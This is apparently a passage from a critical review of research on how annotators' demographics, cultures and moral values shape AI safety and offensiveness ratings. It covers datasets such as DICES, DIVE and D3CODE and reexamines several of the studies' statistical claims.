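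To test whether a GAI could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, keep each person's ratings intact, and recalculate the index. They repeat this many times and count how often a random group produces a more extreme value than the real one. Because about one in 20 groups will pass a 5% threshold by luck, they also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold to limit the share of false discoveries among the results that pass.

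They applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations. The table shows the combinations of ethnicity and gender that passed the test before correction.

| Group | Annotators | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
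| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Only the result for White men remained significant after the correction. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all annotators. There were no significant differences by age or gender alone. The White men's result fits the worry that an annotator pool dominated by one group would miss what others object to, but it comes from nine people.

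Like the nurses in the example, Asian women agreed unusually little with outsiders and even less with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such a group contains subgroups whose members agree more with outsiders. Scattered individual opinions or careless ratings would also produce a low GAI, and the index can't distinguish between these explanations.

The second dataset consists of 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. With so many annotators, even slight patterns can be statistically significant. People aged 18 to 30 had a GAI of only 1.068, which remained significant after correction, as did higher values for several world regions. People over 50 in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) had the highest value, 2.225. This ratio is high because they agreed so little with everyone else, while their agreement with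 each other was unremarkable.

About 40 annotators across all the regions described their gender as neither man nor woman, and this group had a GAI of 2.172. The result is significant after correction according to the text, but only before correction according to the results table.

Prabhakaran and colleagues propose that developers first collect ratings from a broad pool, then use GAI to decide which kinds of diversity to pay for in later rounds. For chatbot safety, they recommend prioritizing the combination of ethnicity and gender over age. This would save money, but with groups as small as those in DICES, a developer could easily drop the wrong one.

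### DIVE and the safety of generated images

Davani also co-authored a larger study of image generators, with bigger groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts, each paired with the image a generator made from it. The pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest in which people tried to make image generators produce unsafe images. Five annotators trained in safety policy had already labelled each pair, and the DIVE team favoured pairs on which opinion was split.

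The team recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. After attention checks, 637 annotators remained. Each rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they personally found the pair and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. The interface hid the image until the annotator chose to see it.

Average differences between groups were small. If a woman and a man rate a pair for personal harm, the chance that the woman gives the higher score is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance that a Black annotator gives a higher score than a White annotator is 0.57, and the chance that a Generation Z annotator gives a higher score than a Generation X annotator is 0.503. All three differences are statistically significant, but the last is too small to matter in practice. The gaps were smaller when people judged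 harm to others.

GAI showed a more specific pattern. Black annotators overall scored 1.12, Black millennials 1.30 and Black members of Generation Z 1.39. These three results remained significant after correction, while Black members of Generation X scored only 1.06. Rastogi and colleagues mistakenly describe the result for Black annotators as low agreement inside the group, but a GAI above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

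To estimate the practical effect, the researchers simulated ordinary safety tests by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Out of 450 pairs in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other annotators would probably have passed. Changing the annotators would therefore change the verdict on about one in 18 of these pairs, which came from a set chosen to be contentious.

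The policy-trained annotators and two automatic safety classifiers missed many cases of bias that the DIVE annotators flagged. In DICES, by contrast, the experts flagged more. Part of this contrast comes from how the DIVE team chose its pairs. Where opinions were equally split, the team preferred pairs that the contestant had submitted as unsafe but most of the policy-trained annotators had judged safe.

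Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers also test whether AI models can stand in for them. *SimBench* (2025) turns the larger part of DICES into 27,748 questions for testing how well language models simulate human answers. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small version of Google's Gemma model the same instructions as their annotators. They measured how well its scores matched each group's using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The average was about 0.02, rising to 0.23 when they told the model to answer as a member of the group. Adding example ratings didn't help consistently.

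The improvement may have little to do with the groups themselves. The correlation rose by a similar amount for every group, so the extra instructions may have made the model's scores more sensible overall. Giving the model the wrong group's description would help to settle this. The Gemma model had only 4 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

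### What the annotators wrote

Numerical ratings don't show why people disagree, but DIVE's annotators could also leave comments. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which Davani also co-authored, analysed all 5,372 comments. A third of the annotators wrote none and 90 wrote more than 20 each, so the comments overrepresent some annotators.

Many comments had little to do with the official categories of bias, violence and sexual content. Image generators often distorted faces and bodies, and some annotators treated this as harm. One described a distorted face as "indicative of pain", while another dismissed a similar flaw as harmless. In 168 comments, people expressed confusion about what they were looking at.

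People also judged different things. The instructions were to give priority to the image, but some rated the intention behind the prompt, and one wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt "definitely" wasn't. A prompt asking for red paint over a sleeping man produced what looked like a man covered in blood. An annotator who relied on the prompt would see paint, but one who imagined coming across the image without it would see a corpse, so two people with the same values could rate it differently.

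"Harm to others" was similarly open, because nobody specified who the others were. On a scale from 0 to 4, White annotators averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others. Black annotators averaged 1.09 and 1.23, a much smaller gap. One possible explanation for the differences between groups is that people react more strongly to images of their own group. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing 350 sexual or gender-related pairs from the comparison of women and men, and 200 pairs about race or nationality from the comparison of White and non-White annotators, but the differences hardly changed.

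Treating one group as simply more sensitive would be misleading. For example, one prompt-image pair had a prompt that used a racial slur against Black people. Every Black annotator who rated it considered the image safe, and every other annotator considered it unsafe.

Values did play some part. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect moral language and found it in 24.4% of the comments but only 7% of the prompts. Annotators agreed slightly less on pairs whose comments appealed to care or purity. Wang and colleagues also argue that the task's instructions shape judgements of harm, but everyone in their study received the same instructions, so it couldn't measure this effect. Röttger and colleagues gave different groups different instructions, so their experiment is better evidence for that claim.

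### Looking for contested cases

The choice of items also affects how much disagreement a study finds. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) object that DICES gathered ratings from varied annotators without systematically seeking cases on which people disagree. The objection is fair for the smaller part of DICES, whose creators balanced conversations already labelled safe and unsafe, but it doesn't apply to DIVE, which sought out cases that split opinion.

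Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 chatbot requests at 11 levels of harm, from innocent to clearly dangerous. They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 versions, mostly from the middle of the range, and 100 people in the United States rated every one from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed more about requests at the middle and upper levels. One contested request was for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. This method can't show how often people disagree about the requests that chatbots ordinarily receive.

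The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when traits could interact. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues say their design limits the 2.3% figure, because requests that range from harmless to dangerous vary more than the people rating them. Experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors, and people with more of it gave higher harm ratings. Ethnicity did not predict ratings by itself, though it slightly changed how people responded to requests involving harm to children.

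GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when shown that person's own ratings than when shown average ratings. Its average error was 26.3 points without any examples, 25.4 with the average ratings for 100 requests, and 19.6 with the person's own ratings. With a summary of the person's values, which the model wrote from those same individual ratings, the error was 23.3.

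## Culture, moral values and whose judgements a model should follow

DICES annotators lived in the United States or India, and DIVE annotators lived in the United States or Britain. Davani's largest study covered much more of the world and tested whether people in different regions find the same comments offensive, and whether their moral values explain the differences.

### The 21-country study

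Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024). They sought at least 500 people per region and 100 per country, and missed the country target only in South Korea (43) and Qatar (57). All participants reported a high level of English.

The 4,554 English social media comments came from two public datasets published by Jigsaw, a Google unit. The researchers chose half of them because the original annotators had tended to disagree about them. Another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. The last 10% contained moral language, which the team found with a classifier trained on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus.

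Each person rated 40 items, including five obviously harmless ones as an attention check. The five-point scale ran from "not offensive at all" (coded 0) to "extremely offensive" (coded 4). At least three people from every region rated each comment. Participants then answered a 36-statement questionnaire that scored them from 1 to 5 on each of six moral foundations. The team released the ratings and moral scores as a dataset, described in *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). GRASP used the same ratings.

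Average ratings were highest in the Arab Culture region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status. The differences are modest, however, with a gap of 0.39 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, between the highest and lowest regions.

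Half the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and insults aimed at a person or group. The definition reduced regional differences only slightly. The F statistic, which compares differences between groups with the variation expected by chance, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so people still had to decide where mild offence begins. As in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, a short definition did not create a common standard.

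The 176 Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, averaging below 0.6, and two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, a much larger share than in most other countries. The low ratings may reflect Chinese norms or just the people the platform supplied. Regional differences persist when China is excluded, but people in countries culturally more similar to the United States then found significantly less offence (p = .005), an association that was not significant with China included (p = .18). Because 4% of the participants can change a result this much, comparisons between the 21 countries need caution.

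Using only English text also limits the findings. People in Egypt or Vietnam who read English well enough to take part probably differ from most of their compatriots in education and exposure to Western media. They may also miss an insult that a native speaker would catch, or react less strongly to swearing in a second language. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not represent their regions, but argue that the study shows what happens in ordinary data labelling, where companies hire English speakers around the world and ignore where they come from. The results are good evidence about that workforce but can't show how offensive Egyptians would find comments in Arabic.

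### Care, purity and Perspective API

To find out why ratings differ by region, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. After showing that both the ratings and all six moral scores differ by region, they added each moral score to the regression of ratings on region and estimated how much of the regional effect passed through it. The mediated effect was significant for care (−0.034, p < .001) and purity (−0.007, p = .004).

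Both effects look small beside a regional gap of 0.39, although the paper gives one figure for all eight regions and it isn't clear which gap it describes. Higher care scores were associated with higher offensiveness ratings most strongly in the Arab Culture region, but with lower ratings in the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Chinese data. Without China, the mediated effects grew to −0.043 and −0.015.

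The study didn't manipulate participants' values, so the analysis can't establish that values caused the ratings. Someone who tends to choose high numbers would score high on both the questionnaire and the offensiveness scale. But that habit should have affected all six foundations, and only two showed a significant effect, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Davani and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a comment is. Its scores correlated best with majority votes from Latin America and the Arab Culture region, and worst with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. They agreed slightly more with individual raters who had higher care scores, and each extra point of care was associated with a 0.027 increase in agreement (p < .001). Purity scores had no significant association with agreement.

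Perspective API's scores may match the ratings of people who score high on care because both are strict, rather than because the tool encodes care as a value. The tool gave these comments fairly high toxicity scores, and people who score high on care also tend to give high ratings. Researchers have little time left to check, because the service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

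### Do moral values matter more than geography?

According to the paper's abstract, moral values play "a far more important role" than geo-cultural distinctions in how people perceive offensiveness. One piece of evidence is that individual differences account for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. But the individual share covers everything that makes one person's ratings higher than another's, including moral values, experience of online abuse, command of English and habits such as avoiding the ends of a scale.

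A rough calculation suggests that care explains little of the variation between individuals. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, and differences between individuals made up 39.5% of the variance, so people typically differ from the average by about 0.8 points. Someone who scores one point above their country's average on care gives ratings only 0.14 points higher. If care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, which is generous for a five-point scale on which most people score high, care would explain about $(0.14/0.8)^2$, or 3%, of the variance between individuals. That is just over 1% of all variance, compared with 3.6% for countries and regions together. The other moral foundations could add something, and errors in the questionnaire probably make the estimate for care too low, but these figures don't support "far more important".

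The second piece of evidence comes from splitting each person's care score into the national average and the person's deviation from it. The deviation had a significant effect (0.14, p < .001) and the national average did not (0.27, p = .087). Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings follow individuals' own values more than national norms. However, the national coefficient is almost twice as large, and it is less certain because it is estimated from 21 countries instead of 4,309 people. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.58, so the data are compatible both with no national effect and with one four times the size of the individual effect.

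*D3CODE* applies the group association index (GAI), which compares agreement within a group to the group's agreement with outsiders, to both regions and clusters of people with similar moral profiles. The regions generally have more distinct views than the clusters.

These results are compatible because the variance shares and the care coefficients describe how strict people are on average, while GAI depends on which comments they object to. For example, a Brazilian and a German who both score high on care might both be a little stricter than their compatriots, but one might object most to insults about religion and the other to insults about ethnicity. People from the same region are more likely to have learned which words and topics are insulting there, which would help them agree about particular comments.

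Other datasets also suggest that ratings depend on the combination of annotator and comment. *Who and What?* reanalysed two English datasets in full, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness. Once the models accounted for each annotator's general strictness, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. But in the offensiveness data, hateful words influenced the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones.

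### From annotators' values to a model's

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to reflect or adapt to differing human values instead of one merged set. Davani and colleagues propose that developers align models with the moral foundations people care about instead of focusing mainly on demographics. They suggest this could be effective and efficient, but they did not train a model to test it. They also say they are not arguing for recruiting annotators according to a distribution of moral values.

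The idea is attractive because it doesn't treat everyone in a country as having the same values. But care has only a small effect, so a developer who knew someone's moral scores would learn little about which comments that person finds offensive. Similarly, in PLURIHARMS, examples of a person's own ratings helped GPT-4.1 predict their harm ratings more than a summary of their values did.

A model that follows a community's values can also harm people in that community. A community with strong purity concerns might want a chatbot to refuse frank questions about sex, including questions from teenagers who need the answers. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by cultural values can conflict with equity for marginalised groups in the same society. They call for developers to work with communities, and for international regulation to protect vulnerable people's human rights.

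This warning is in tension with the ethics statement in *D3CODE* that no group's labels are more "correct" than another's. If most annotators in a country see nothing wrong with an insult to gay people, protecting gay people there means giving some labels more weight than others. The two positions are consistent only if the statement is about describing annotators' views. A dataset can record every group's view without ranking them, but a developer can't decide from the labels alone what the model should do.

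In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of perspectivism as a whole. They support keeping differing labels, but object that researchers often leave their value judgements unstated. Somebody has to decide whether a task has a correct answer, whose views count and how much disagreement is acceptable, and the people affected can't easily challenge those decisions if they are left implicit.

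Fleisig and colleagues also distinguish statistical bias from prejudice. An annotator whose label is far from the average is statistically biased, but she may understand an insult better than the others because it targets her own community, in which case the average label is the prejudiced one. They describe a range from democratic labelling, where everyone's vote counts equally, to expert-driven labelling, where some people's knowledge counts for more, and they treat lived experience as a form of expertise. Democratic labelling might suit questions about a community's rules of conduct, while expert-driven labelling might suit medical questions.

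In their view, giving each user a personalised model wouldn't avoid the problem, because it could reinforce misinformation the user already believes. Developers would still have to decide when personalisation is appropriate. Some conflicts are easier to resolve because a model can often satisfy both preferences, such as when one annotator prefers a concise answer and another a non-discriminatory one.

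### Training models on different groups' feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of annotators changes a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then fine-tuned seven language models on feedback from different groups, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

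Training on different groups' feedback produced small but measurable differences between models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's (p = .002). Emotional awareness scores were about five points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

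How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. The table shows the change in toxicity relative to the same models without fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

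Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement makes models safer, since using all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them separate, even though an average, like a majority vote, merges them into one label. The benefit may therefore come more from letting every rating affect the label, including how strongly each person felt, than from preserving separate views. The comparison with full agreement in the last row is also weak, because participants disagreed about 85% of the answers, which left those models with very little training data.

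The bigger difficulty is that GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Its scores matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether they matched the judgements of each group. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did. GPT-4o-mini's lower emotional awareness scores for models trained on Black participants' feedback may therefore reflect a standard closer to the White participants'. Researchers would have to ask people from a group to find out whether a model serves that group better.

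### Culture beyond demographics

Apparent differences between countries could actually be demographic, for example if one country's annotators are younger. Davani's study controlled for demographic variables only one at a time. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo controlled for them jointly in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). They screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic background of annotators, including D3CODE, DIVE and the larger part of DICES.

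They assigned annotators to cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression. Adding the zones to a multilevel model improved its fit in six of the eight datasets, but not in DIVE or one other, after controlling for the available data on age, gender and ethnicity.

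The zones accounted for 5.2% of the variance between annotators in D3CODE, compared with 0.8% for age and gender. This share is small but exceeds the 3% that care might explain on the generous assumption above. Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual moral values may predict safety ratings better than demographics do. Moral values are expensive to collect, as they note, whereas a person's country of birth can be collected with one question.

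To estimate the practical effect, they divided the map into four quadrants and counted an item as culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. One comment in D3CODE called the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting" and wondered how many decades it would need to "wise up". None of the eight annotators from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

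Of the 4,453 D3CODE comments they could test, 485 (10.9%) were culturally sensitive, and the rate was similar in most of the other datasets. These rates are shares of all tested items, including safe ones, although the paper's conclusion describes them as about 10% of unsafe items being missed. The number a developer would miss depends on which annotators are absent. In D3CODE, 289 comments would pass as safe without annotators from traditional, survival-oriented countries, compared with only 12 without annotators from secular, survival-oriented countries.

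The 10% figure also depends on lenient rules. Any rating above zero counted as unsafe, and a quadrant needed only three votes to be counted. If only two quadrants had enough votes, an item could qualify when two of three people in one objected and none of the three in the other did. Some of these items must be due to chance. Under a stricter probability threshold, the overall rate falls to about 3%. Half the comments in D3CODE were chosen to provoke disagreement, so the rate in ordinary online discussion is probably lower.

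Saakyan and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the missing annotators. They fine-tuned two models and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict each quadrant's verdict. On D3CODE, none consistently beat a baseline that labelled every comment unsafe. All four models are small, so the strongest current models might do better. Fine-tuned models were more useful for finding contested comments. On a test set split evenly between culturally sensitive and unanimously safe comments, a small Gemma model reached an F1 of 72. A developer with a limited budget could use such a model to choose which comments to send to annotators from several cultures.

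### Testing a model's cultural intelligence

Davani's recent work extends the question from judging offensive text to how a chatbot should answer people from different cultures. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), which Davani co-authored, divides cultural intelligence into three parts. Cultural sensing is recognising that a question depends on culture. Cultural scoping is working out which culture is relevant, and cultural fluency is giving an accurate and appropriate answer that doesn't stereotype the culture.

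If a user asks whether it is polite to leave food on your plate, a model should recognise that customs differ and that the user hasn't mentioned a country. It could then explain that leftovers can signal abundance in China but waste or dislike in Japan. By contrast, the chemical symbol for gold is the same everywhere, so a model that adds cultural context to that answer has failed at sensing when culture is relevant.

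Developers can check some answers against a database of cultural facts, but they need people to judge whether an answer is appropriate. Dev and colleagues warn that without diverse annotators, a model may earn a high score for fluency just by meeting the dominant culture's expectations. The framework is a plan for building such tests and includes no model scores.

Dev and colleagues also address local norms that harm people. They note that communities argue about their own norms, and that a test that rewards following the dominant ones could reinforce oppression. They recommend recording norms explicitly, so that developers can follow the desirable ones and override the harmful ones. Recording norms makes the choice visible, as Fleisig and colleagues ask, but the AI company still decides which norms are harmful.
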